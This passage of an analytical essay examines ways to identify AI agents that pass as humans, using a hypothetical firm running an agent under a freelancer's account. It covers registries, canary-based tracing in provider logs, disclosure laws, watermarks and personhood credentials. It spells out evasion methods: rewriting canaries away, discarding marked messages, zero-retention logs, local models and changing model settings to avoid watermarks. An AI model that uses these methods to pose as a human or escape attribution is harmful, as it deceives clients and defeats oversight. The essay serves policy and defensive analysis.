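According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require large platforms to admit authorised agents on the same terms as their users. The companies that supply those agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, and NIST would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity. The bill would register the suppliers of agents, whereas Hadfield and her co-authors would register each agent and its principal. It has been in committee since July.

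The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database, but Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside this category. An amendment has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Hadfield notes that China has registers of algorithms and chatbots. Such registers list products and do not connect a particular agent with the person it acts for.

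Tome (2026), in *Why We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now*, reports that since March 2026 Amazon has contractually required agents used by its sellers and outside developers to identify themselves as automated at all times. "Know your agent" is the industry's name for checks modelled on "know your customer". Tome criticises current versions for relying on self-reporting, which a dishonest operator can easily fake.

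### The agent that never shows an ID

Larkmoor could ignore all of this. Its agent logs in with Petrie's password, and the marketplace has no reason to ask a human freelancer for an agent ID. The register lists only the agents of those who complied, so a search for the agent behind Petrie's account would find nothing, just as it would for a freelancer who does all her own work. The comparison with number plates fails here because the police can see that a car without a plate is a car, whereas an agent using a browser under Petrie's name looks like Petrie.

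The AI AGENT Act has the same gap. It assumes agents will enter a platform through a separate "door", as Davis Wright Tremaine puts it, and does not deal with an agent that controls a browser and acts "as" the user. Ramil and colleagues' model puts humans and agents in separate classes and lets humans log in as they do now, so an agent with Petrie's password would presumably pass as Petrie.

Supporters of registration acknowledge that it can be evaded. Blycha and colleagues concede that a participant with enough means and motive can stay outside their system. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration will fail partly because agents can lie about who they are, and partly because the businesses they deal with may not want to know. Some platforms willingly host AI-written material without checking its source. Others avoid checks because they cost money and drive customers away.

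Rewards would encourage honest users to register. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes legal protections for those who register fully enough, with a top tier that also requires a surety bond, a financial guarantee that the principal will meet its obligations. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised. A register could help such agents regain access. Ashby would accept such an offer, since he loses nothing if Voss knows that an agent is buying her drawings. Larkmoor would probably refuse, because its clients think they are hiring Petrie.

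If Larkmoor needed a registry entry, it could use someone else's name for that too. Chan and colleagues warned that people could lend their IDs, or use them to get things for others, as adults buy alcohol for minors. Larkmoor could pay Petrie a little more to register as the agent's principal. The registry would then hold a real passport and a genuine signature from Petrie, who would not be the real principal. The design by Hadfield and colleagues includes no step that checks who gives the agent its instructions, the check that FATF calls verifying status.

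### An agent ID or proof of a person

One reply is to require every user to show either an agent ID or proof of being human, since an unregistered agent could provide neither. Chan and colleagues suggested an early version based on CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from software. Anyone who failed would have to show an ID or accept a restricted service. They saw this as a stopgap because software was getting better at passing the tests.

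The reply therefore depends on a test of humanity that agents cannot pass, and a later section examines the candidates. Petrie would have passed any such test on the day she opened her account, so the marketplace would have to repeat it when someone accepts a contract or withdraws money. Even then, Petrie might take the test on her phone to keep receiving her payment of $150 a month.

Supporters also disagree about whether people would face new checks. Arbel and colleagues promise that people acting for themselves would face none, so someone shopping online would go through the same steps as today. But Larkmoor's agent already gets through those steps. Hadfield and colleagues accept that people may have to prove they are not agents, and want to keep the inconvenience small. It is hard to see how a register could spare people new checks and also catch agents that pose as people.

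Limiting the checks to risky acts makes them less of a burden but may miss Petrie's account. Chan and colleagues would begin with large payments and with services that let an AI contact people, including platforms for small paid tasks, which are similar to a freelance marketplace. But few people would call an article about vitamins risky, and the harm comes from running hundreds of accounts that each look trivial. The marketplace may also earn a commission on Petrie's work, so it has little reason to test her unless the law requires its competitors to do the same.

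### Penalties for unregistered agents

Arbel and colleagues would require agents that take economically significant actions to be registered, and businesses that deal with them to check that they are. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. A milder version would apply only to areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

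Shared liability would give the marketplace a reason to care whether an account is run by an agent, but only if the law said when it should have realised this. Petrie's account answers messages at four in the morning and delivers six articles a day, but a human freelancer who works odd hours and uses AI properly might do the same. Without some standard for interpreting such signs, the safest course for a marketplace would be to avoid looking for them. Shutting unregistered agents out of the financial system would not affect this account either, if the fees are paid to Petrie.

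A duty to register would be more useful against Larkmoor itself. Prosecutors would have to prove only that Larkmoor ran an agent without an entry, not that any client was deceived or lost money. The duty would also reduce a problem that the legal scholar Noam Kolt found in existing law, as Blycha and colleagues report. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs can depend on the principal's control over the agent, so an operator might escape liability by failing to control its agent. A duty to register would apply however little Larkmoor supervised its agent.

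The penalty works only if someone finds Larkmoor. If the account earns $3,000 a month, Larkmoor keeps $34,200 a year after paying Petrie, and it would lose all of that by registering openly. If the chance of getting caught in a given year is one in fifty, the fine would have to exceed $1.7 million per account to make breaking the rule unprofitable. If the chance is one in four, a fine of about $137,000 would be enough. A register cannot make an agent that was never on it easier to catch, so the evidence against Larkmoor has to come from somewhere else.

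## The case for tracing agents through AI companies' records

Larkmoor's provider already holds some of that evidence in its logs. Chocron and colleagues think such records make a universal register unnecessary, because most capable agents depend on a hosted model. The difficulty is finding which of a provider's millions of records belongs to the agent a victim has met.

The researchers call this step agent attribution, which means linking something an agent did to the operator's account with the provider. It requires nothing from the operator, so it could reach a firm like Larkmoor that would never register. It could also help with accidents, such as the researchers' example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends another company's service millions of queries an hour. That company can see the traffic slowing down its service but doesn't know whom to contact. If it could give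 the provider enough detail to find the agent, the provider could warn its customer or stop the agent.

The usual ways of finding someone online stop short of the operator. An agent can keep changing its internet address, which at best leads to a hosting company. The marketplace's records lead to Petrie. Response times and vocabulary may reveal that an agent is at work, but not which of a provider's customers deployed it. A court can order a provider to disclose an account, but investigators must first identify the provider and roughly which session they want. (A session is one run of exchanges between an agent and its model, such as a conversation.)

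### From a client's message to Larkmoor's account

The proposed solution is to mark something the agent will read. The mark is called a canary: a distinctive signal that the provider can later find in its logs. Besides the agent, the operator, the provider and the victim, the method needs an authority that investigates for the victim. Suppose one of Petrie's clients complains of hidden advertising in her articles, and an investigator takes up the case. The method then has four steps:

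1. The investigator writes to the account as a client and puts a canary in the message. The agent passes the message to its model, because it needs the model to write a reply.
2. The investigator notes the time and asks each participating provider to search the sessions active just before and after it.
3. Each provider searches its own logs for the canary. The investigator sees nothing of other customers' sessions.
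4. The provider produces a ranked list of matching sessions, each linked to an account. It can warn or suspend a customer itself, or hand over the list for investigation or legal process.

Writing to the agent works only if it answers messages. If it chooses whom to contact, the investigator has to predict where it will go next and leave the canary there. For example, an agent working through a company's staff will probably soon contact employees it hasn't yet reached. If the investigator guesses wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing, but no one is wrongly accused.

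A match shows only that a model read the message. If the session belonged to an account in Petrie's own name, she might be an ordinary freelancer using AI. If it belonged to Larkmoor, the marketplace would have the mismatch between names that it could not find by itself. The session might also contain Larkmoor's instructions to the agent, which would be better evidence of control than anything on a registration form.

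Other software may also have read the canary. If the investigator used an AI assistant to polish the message, the canary would appear in that session too. The problem is worse on a public web page, where any visiting agent could read the canary.

### Reference codes and habits of speech

The simplest kind of canary, a lexical canary, is an exact string of characters, such as an invented invoice number or file name. If the string is long and random, an unrelated session will almost never contain it. Any long passage that is unique within the time window also works, so a client's original complaint might serve without anyone planting a string.

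Lexical canaries are enough when the operator isn't trying to hide. In tests without filtering, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they put into a web server's replies. Ordinary software can still lose a code, for instance when speech recognition transcribes it wrongly or a web scraper discards part of a page. When a language model extracted the text from web pages, the eight most durable kinds of visible marker each survived more than 60% of the time.

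An operator who rewrites incoming messages can destroy an exact string without knowing it was there. For these cases, the researchers use semantic canaries, which lie in a text's meaning, style or structure. For conversations, they list 30 writing habits, such as conceding a point and then reversing it, citing bodily sensations as evidence, and opening or closing with a rhetorical question. A client might combine all three by writing: "Granted, the last article was well researched, yet it read like an advertisement. My gut tells me readers noticed. Wouldn't you have?" For web pages, they list 28 features, mostly kinds of site, such as gambling, health or a niche hobby. A small classifier looks for the features in the session's text or in the model's internal activity.

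A single habit, such as asking rhetorical questions, is too common to identify anyone, so the method relies on combinations. The investigator draws *k* features at random from the list and plants all of them, and a session matches if the provider finds at least *m* of the *k*. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, a session still matches if two features are lost. The operator may know the whole list but doesn't know which five features the investigator drew, and there are 142,506 ways to draw five from 30.

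*Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small follow-up test, illustrates the value of planting a spare canary. It used 200 synthetic chats and a crude keyword detector. When a match required two features, planting three instead of two raised recovery after paraphrasing from 47.5% to 78.5%. Requiring all three lowered recovery to 32%. Neither two-feature rule produced a false match among 200 unmarked chats, but even if the real false-match rate were 0.5%, a sample that small would contain no false matches more than a third of the time.

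### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. For the conversations, a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges, playing both the person and the assistant. For the web pages, the researchers planted canaries in real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For the hacking exercises, an AI agent tried to break into fifteen purpose-built websites and find a piece of text hidden on each.

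The researchers planted five features each time, then tried two kinds of evasion. In general rephrasing, the operator's software rewrites everything without having the list of features. In targeted rewriting, it has the list and changes any listed feature it detects.

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Found without rewriting | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
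|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The method works well against an operator who does nothing, and fairly well against one who rephrases everything. Targeted rewriting defeats it in most conversations. The researchers think this is because a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text, whereas a short conversation shows each feature in fewer places. The choice of features may matter too. In theory, every canary should carry information the agent needs, so that removing it harms the agent's work. A scraper may well need to know that a page belongs to a clinic, but Larkmoor's agent can write about vitamins without a client's rhetorical questions. Petrie's account operates through messages, so its case falls in the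 row with the weakest results.

These figures may not carry over to real traffic. The same small model played all the "people" in the conversations, and real clients may show these habits more often, or several at once, which would produce more false matches. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text in which to find features, and the researchers ran no test with matched lengths. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions, so a single extra match would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. The figures in the last column also don't cover innocent text that an operator's software has rewritten, although rewriting might create listed features by accident.

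### What evasion costs the operator

The investigator can counter rewriting by planting more features. With nine in each conversation, Chocron and colleagues still recovered 84.7% after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also damaged the messages, which grew to 210% of their original length and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. Losing that many product names, deadlines and word counts from briefs would soon drive away a freelancer's clients.

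But the investigator has to accept a fairly loose match to get that result. With nine planted features, 92% of conversations were still traceable after targeted rewriting when a match required two features, and 47% when it required four. Requiring more features means fewer innocent customers are accused, but it makes evasion easier.

In the hacking exercises, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% in one set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another. Rewriting plausibly lowers the success rate, but the size of the drop is uncertain, because the rate varied between 21% and 50% when canaries were planted without any rewriting. The rewriting was also done by small models in both settings, and a better model might preserve more of what the agent needs. But an operator who used a hosted model for the rewriting would leave the original message in that provider's logs.

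The operator could instead discard every message that contains enough listed features to match. This stops the search, but it also discards innocent messages, because the operator has to count all the listed features while the provider looks only for the planted ones. In the hacking exercises, an ordinary session set off an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors. At strict settings, an operator would have to discard 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of web pages or 42.7% of hacking sessions. Larkmoor could hardly turn away five out of six clients, but a scammer who can contact another thousand people for almost nothing might accept the loss.

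The investigator's advantage is smaller than these costs might suggest. An operator must reliably remove 28 of the 30 features to be certain of escaping a three-of-five rule, but removing 20 would be enough about 81% of the time, by the researchers' own formula. Targeted rewriting succeeded at roughly that rate in the conversation test.

### One session among ten thousand

Even with a false-match rate of 1.5%, a search of many sessions would return many innocent ones. Suppose 10,000 sessions were active in the time window and one belonged to Larkmoor's agent. The three-of-five rule would probably find that session, along with about 150 innocent ones. The strictest rule that Chocron and colleagues report for conversations, six features out of nine, has a false-match rate of 0.2%. It would return about 20 innocent sessions but miss the real one about a fifth of the time.

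| Rule for conversations | Chance of finding the real session | Innocent matches among 10,000 sessions | Chance that a given match is the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 96.4% | about 150 | about 1 in 157 |
| 6 of 9 | 79.0% | about 20 | about 1 in 26 |

Both rows assume that the operator rewrites nothing. If the operator rephrases everything, the investigator can restore recovery to 97.6% by accepting a match on two features out of five, but the false-match rate then rises to 14.2%, or 1,420 innocent sessions in 10,000. The window may also hold far more sessions than that. The researchers write of searching "millions of concurrent sessions", and even a false-match rate of 0.2% yields 2,000 innocent matches in a million sessions. Every additional provider that runs the search adds more false matches.

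The researchers reply that the list is only a starting point. They compare it to alerts from an intrusion-detection system, which staff review before acting. The list is ranked, so a session with all five features would appear above one with three. They want providers to set thresholds according to the consequences of a mistake and to review each match before acting on it.

Further evidence could shorten the list quickly. The agent signs its messages as Joan Petrie, so the provider could check which of the 150 sessions contain her name. It could also compare the times of the model calls with the times of her account's messages. The investigator could send another message with newly drawn features. If false matches were independent, a second message would reduce the 150 innocent accounts to about two, and a third would probably remove those, while the real account would match all three messages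 about 90% of the time. But false matches are unlikely to be fully independent, because an agent that serves a law firm, for example, may process Latin phrases and cited authorities all day and could match repeatedly.

A match might therefore justify a closer look at an account, but suspending a customer or naming one in court requires evidence that doesn't depend on the detector. A customer who disputes the match may struggle to find out how often the detector errs on sessions like theirs. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping records of systems with many agents, notes that parties are routinely denied evidence from proprietary systems that others use against them.

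Even a correct match identifies an account and may not identify the operator. Some businesses sell access to other companies' models or build voice agents on top of them. If such a business pays for model use through its own account, the search leads only to that business, and the investigator then has to ask it about its customer. The account could also be in someone else's name, perhaps even Petrie's. A later section covers how much providers know about their customers.

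### Which company to ask, and what it still holds

The investigator may not know which provider to approach. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify the model behind a hacking agent. Decoy services offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords, but first require the agent to name its model or write a short report. If the stated name isn't usable, a classifier compares the writing with samples from known models. The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the writing still helped identify the model when agents had been told to lie about it. Knowing the model narrows the search for the provider but may not end it, because several companies can host the same openly available model.

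The provider must also still have the text. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and responses from business and developer use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect others from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a similar 30-day limit, with exceptions for the law and for enforcing its usage policy. Thirty days is enough for an investigator who plants a canary and asks promptly. A client who finds the hidden advertising three months later will have to wait for the agent's next message, because the provider has probably deleted the earlier ones.

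Both companies offer "zero data retention" to customers they approve, which keeps those customers' text out of the logs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse across several interactions while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or is encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but does not see the text. Customers may choose to share more, but Larkmoor would be very unlikely to share evidence against itself.

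Anthropic briefly required business customers who used its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that by September the company was backing away from the requirement, after businesses complained that they could not easily use the models with sensitive information. This is a problem for the tracing method, which relies on operators wanting the most capable models, because those are the models for which large customers have pressed hardest to keep their text out of the logs.

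The gap is probably narrower for small operators. OpenAI approves each zero-retention customer individually, and a marketing firm with a few hundred borrowed freelance accounts might not want to draw attention by applying. OpenAI can also withdraw the option from specific customers to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic may still store text under zero-retention agreements to combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its automated safety checks. A provider could also watch for a canary as it processes each request, if the investigator sent the details beforehand, but monitoring live traffic is more intrusive than searching a few minutes of stored records.

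The search also scores each session separately, so it could miss an agent that handles one client across several sessions if no single session contains three of the five features. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, study a related problem, in which one attacker sends malicious instructions to several of a company's agents at different times. They compare the wording of the instructions and the sequence of tools each agent used. Their method ranked a pair of sessions from the same attacker above an unrelated pair 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It relies on a shared gateway that monitors all of the company's agents, so it could help a provider connect its own sessions with each other but not with a rival's.

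Tracing agents this way requires providers to take part. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest provider that runs the search and reports what it finds. This assumption is reasonable when the suspect is an ordinary customer such as Larkmoor, whom the provider usually has little reason to protect. It is weaker when the provider runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Models on the operator's own machines

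The procedure fails against an operator who runs a downloaded model privately. If the operator rents the computer, the rental company has billing details and knows when the machine was running, but it would not normally keep a prompt log that could be searched.

Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out, but they note that their method still covers openly available models when another company hosts them. They also cite serious attackers who used hosted models. Anthropic reported that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. Another attacker, apparently working alone, reportedly used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together to break into several Mexican government bodies.

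These cases show that capable attackers sometimes accept the risk of using a provider, but not how many avoid providers. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its model. A group that ran its own model would not appear in any provider's report.

The researchers' hacking agent suggests how much a private model can do. It ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, and they ran their experiments on a single graphics card. Without canaries or rewriting, the agent solved 46% of the challenges, most of which were easy. A similar model could probably write Larkmoor's product comparisons too.

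## The case for making AI declare and mark itself

Registration and tracing both aim to find Larkmoor. A client about to hire Petrie may only want to know whether a person is answering her messages, and some lawmakers want the AI system to disclose this. An agent could state at the start of a conversation that it is an AI, or its text could carry a hidden mark that software can detect. Either way, the companies that build AI systems would do much of the work, and there are far fewer of them than accounts to check.

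### American bot laws

California passed an early law of this kind in 2018, the one Arbel and colleagues cite. It defines a bot as an automated account where people are responsible for practically none of the posts or actions. The law bans using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the law.

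Petrie's account fits the definition of a bot, and Larkmoor is the one using it. The rest would be harder to prove. Larkmoor wants clients to think they have hired a human, but if the articles are accurate and arrive on time, it could argue that it deceived nobody about their content. It could also have an employee write a third of the messages, and the account might then no longer count as a bot.

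Later state laws depend less on intent. A 2025 Maine law requires a business that uses a chatbot with consumers to give clear notice if a reasonable person might otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. Both laws protect consumers, so they may not protect a company that hires a freelancer. Many states have also passed laws against AI impersonation, but Wiley Rein's *Is This Real?* explains that these mostly concern copying someone's identity without consent. Because Petrie consented, they may not apply here either.

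### The European duty to inform

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, does not depend on intent either. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the exception to cases where almost no doubt remains that the system is an AI. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough.

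The Commission expects agents to also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". Petrie's client would then learn about Larkmoor from the agent's first message. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 itself mentions only the fact that people are interacting with an AI, so a court might not enforce the additional disclosure.

The duty covers an agent that writes through a person's account. The Commission considers who conducts the conversation, whatever name is on the account, and its examples include agents that manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or post on social networks. The duty does not apply if a freelancer properly reviews an AI's drafts and sends them herself, because she is then the one talking to the client. An agent is not exempt just because a human could have stepped in. The agent on Petrie's account must therefore declare itself. A regulator who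 saw only the messages could not distinguish its case from the freelancer's.

The Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Larkmoor is probably a provider because it built an agent for its own use on top of another company's model. It runs the agent under Petrie's name instead of its own, but a court is very unlikely to accept that as a defence. Supplying the model does not by itself give the company that hosts it a duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages that company to help.

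Larkmoor is also a "deployer", because it decides what the agent is for and how to use it. Petrie decides nothing, and the marketplace only passes on content, so neither is a deployer. The supplement maker isn't one either, as long as it orders publicity and leaves the use of AI to Larkmoor.

Deployers have to label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Ordinary product descriptions are exempt, but health claims can bring them within the rule, so some of the vitamin articles would probably need a label. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility. A client's editor who checks an article before publishing it could therefore remove the need for a label without learning that an AI wrote it.

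Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. If Larkmoor has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine for a violation would be €60,000. That is well below the fine of $137,000 per account needed to make hiding an agent unprofitable when one offender in four gets caught.

### Instagram's label for AI-generated people

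Platforms can also impose their own disclosure rules. On 31 August 2026, Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and announced that it would limit recommendations for accounts that feature AI-generated people without using the label. According to Clarke (2026), in *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*, users had complained about profiles that appeared to show real people but were AI-generated. Bell (2026), in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, points out that the app is not cracking down on other kinds of low-quality AI content.

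The rule depends on whether the person in the pictures exists. Humans who run the profile of an invented fashion model must use the label, but an AI agent that runs a real woman's profile with her own photographs would not need it. Petrie's picture is genuine, so a similar rule on the freelance marketplace would not cover her account.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports a remark by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. The owner of an invented influencer therefore has to weigh a fairly certain loss of engagement from a label against the chance that Instagram notices the label is missing. Compliance will be hard to measure from outside, because a count of unlabelled AI profiles would miss the ones that pass as human.

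### How a text watermark works

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The duty has applied to new systems since August and to older ones since 2 December 2026. From 2 February 2027, different companies' watermark detection must also work together, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Browser actions such as clicking "accept" are exempt, so an agent that only buys things may leave no mark.

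An image file can carry a signed note in its metadata. Plain text loses such a note as soon as someone copies it, so the mark has to lie in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), after giving every possible next token a score. Adobe describes how the scheme changes this process:

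1. Before each choice, the software uses the preceding text to split the possible tokens into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but anyone who knows the rule can repeat it.
2. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often than it otherwise would.
3. A detector that knows the rule later reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

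Someone who writes without the scheme will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector calculates how far a text departs from that:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of possible tokens on the green list. γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation from that number.

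If each token is a whole word and half of all words are green at each step, an unmarked 200-word article should have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. An article with 130 green words is 30 above that, so its *z* is about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 times. A 25-word message with the same 65% share of green words has a *z* of only 1.5, which roughly one unmarked message in fifteen would reach. At this share, it takes about 178 words to reach a *z* of 4, and many replies to clients are much shorter.

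A marketplace could get around this by pooling an account's messages. Twenty messages of 25 words make 500 words, and the same share of green words then gives a *z* of 6.7. The marketplace could therefore test Petrie's account much more reliably than a client who has received a single reply.

Editing weakens the signal more than in proportion to the number of words changed. In the simplest version, each word's colour depends on the word before it, so replacing one word can also change the colour of the next. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, about 56% of positions keep both the original word and its predecessor, and the article's *z* falls from 4.2 to about 2.4. If the colour depended on the four preceding words, 24% of positions would be intact and *z* would fall to about 1. Real edits tend to come in clusters, which weakens the signal less.

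### Marks on Claude's and ChatGPT's text

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words could come next, a model normally picks one using a random number. Anthropic instead uses a secret key and the few preceding words to make the choice. Claude should still write "grey" and "overcast" about as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether a long series of word choices matches the key.

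The watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. It is weak in short passages, in code and in factual sentences that leave little choice of words. Light editing probably won't remove it completely, but a full rewrite will.

By December the marks covered nearly every Claude model on offer, including those available through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes certain settings, such as the "temperature", which controls how varied the word choices are. Larkmoor might avoid the mark by using one of those models and changing its temperature.

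OpenAI has been more cautious. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that in October text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU was due to carry the watermark within weeks, while business customers who reach OpenAI's models through their own software could opt in. Larkmoor is one of these customers and would be very unlikely to opt in.

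OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens, with a target of 1% false positives. Changing a quarter of the words cuts the catch rate to 17%. Suppose a marketplace tests 10,000 passages of this length, of which 1,000 carry the mark. The detector would catch about 800 of them and wrongly flag about 90 others. If a quarter of the words in each marked passage had been changed, it would catch only 170 and still wrongly flag about 90, so about one flag in three would be false.

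Petrie's client can't run such a test on Claude's text anyway. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, and plans to widen access later. Anthropic says this is consistent with its commitments under the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking, but the Commission's guidelines expect anyone who may come across the content to have a way to detect the mark. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early watermark in 2022, was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools. One reason to be cautious about wider access is that an operator with free use of a detector could keep rewriting a text until the mark no longer showed.

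### Objections to marking

Some writers object that watermarking makes text worse. Gruber (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool that chooses words for any reason other than meaning and quality corrupts the writing. The objection has some force against the green-list scheme, which favours certain words at each step. It is weaker against Anthropic's method, because a random number would have settled the same word choices anyway. Anthropic also points to a test in which Google watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's answers and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, accepts that quality can suffer in texts below about 150 words.

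Mike Masnick of Techdirt worries more about false accusations. He argues that a watermark reduces many ways of using AI to a yes or no, and that people who dislike all AI will use it against writers who only had AI check their work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers' own releases could end up with an AI signature if they use Claude to tidy them up. Anthropic replies that proofreading usually changes too few words to leave a detectable mark.

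Translation is a better example for Masnick's argument. The Commission counts AI translation among the minor alterations that need no mark, but Claude chooses every word of a translation, so its translations carry the full watermark. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, concludes that this kind of watermark will mark some text it shouldn't and miss some it should, even when nobody is trying to defeat it. For accounts like Petrie's, these errors affect the wrong people, because a freelancer who openly has her own articles translated gets a strong mark, while Larkmoor can avoid one by changing its model or settings.

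### Recognising a model by its style

Model fingerprinting infers which model wrote a text from habits of vocabulary and phrasing, as Pasquini and colleagues did with hacking agents, and needs no help from the company that made the model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary chatbots. They trained a classifier to recognise whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time on answers not used in training, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the evidence lay in how often each model used particular words, but the classifier could still find traces of the original model after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text.

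That makes a fingerprint harder to edit away than a watermark, and it could work on a downloaded model that carries no mark. But a fingerprint alone is weak evidence against an account. The 97.1% comes from a test with only five models as possible answers, so a classifier trained this way would attribute a human's article, or a sixth model's, to one of those five. A 25-word reply shows few of a model's habits, and Larkmoor could tell its agent to write in an unusual style. Someone would also have to retrain the classifier whenever a company released a new model.

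### The same mark on different accounts

The table compares five freelance accounts that deal with clients in the EU:

| Behind the account | Must an AI declare itself to clients? | Detectable Claude watermark in a long article? |
|---|---|---|
| A freelancer writes, and Claude corrects the commas | No | Probably not |
| A freelancer writes in Polish, and Claude translates | No | Yes |
| Claude drafts, and a freelancer checks and sends | No | Yes |
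| Larkmoor's agent writes with Claude and sends | Yes | Yes |
| Larkmoor's agent writes with a downloaded, unmarked model and sends | Yes | No |

The detector cannot tell the three watermarked accounts apart, although a person is in charge of two of them. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

The mark doesn't identify the operator either. Under the European Commission's guidelines, marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. An investigator who finds Claude's watermark in Petrie's articles knows that Anthropic's logs are worth searching, but still has to find the account there. A client who finds it can only ask Petrie. Larkmoor's agent could reply, as Petrie, that she uses Claude to polish her English, and nothing in the mark would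 contradict that.

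## The case for verifying people, and the problem of hired fronts

Petrie's client learns little from a watermark, since many honest freelancers use Claude too. Some researchers would let people prove that they are human instead of looking for the AI. A person would enrol once, and websites could then be wary of accounts without this proof. This is usually called proof of personhood. The credential shows that its holder is a unique human, without necessarily showing which one.

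Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, gave the first full account of how verifying people could work against AI. They argue that tests for spotting AI get weaker as AI improves, and that this already applies to CAPTCHAs, selfies with a driving licence and live video calls. AI cannot pass for a person offline or forge well-made cryptography, and these limits should last longer. A credential that relies on both should therefore outlast any detector. It also does no harm to a freelancer who has Claude correct her punctuation, because she is still a person.

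### Proving it without giving a name

One common design works like this:

1. Petrie's phone creates a secret number. She shows an issuer her passport, and the issuer checks that she is a real person who has not already had a credential from it.
2. The issuer adds a scrambled form of her secret to its list of valid credentials.
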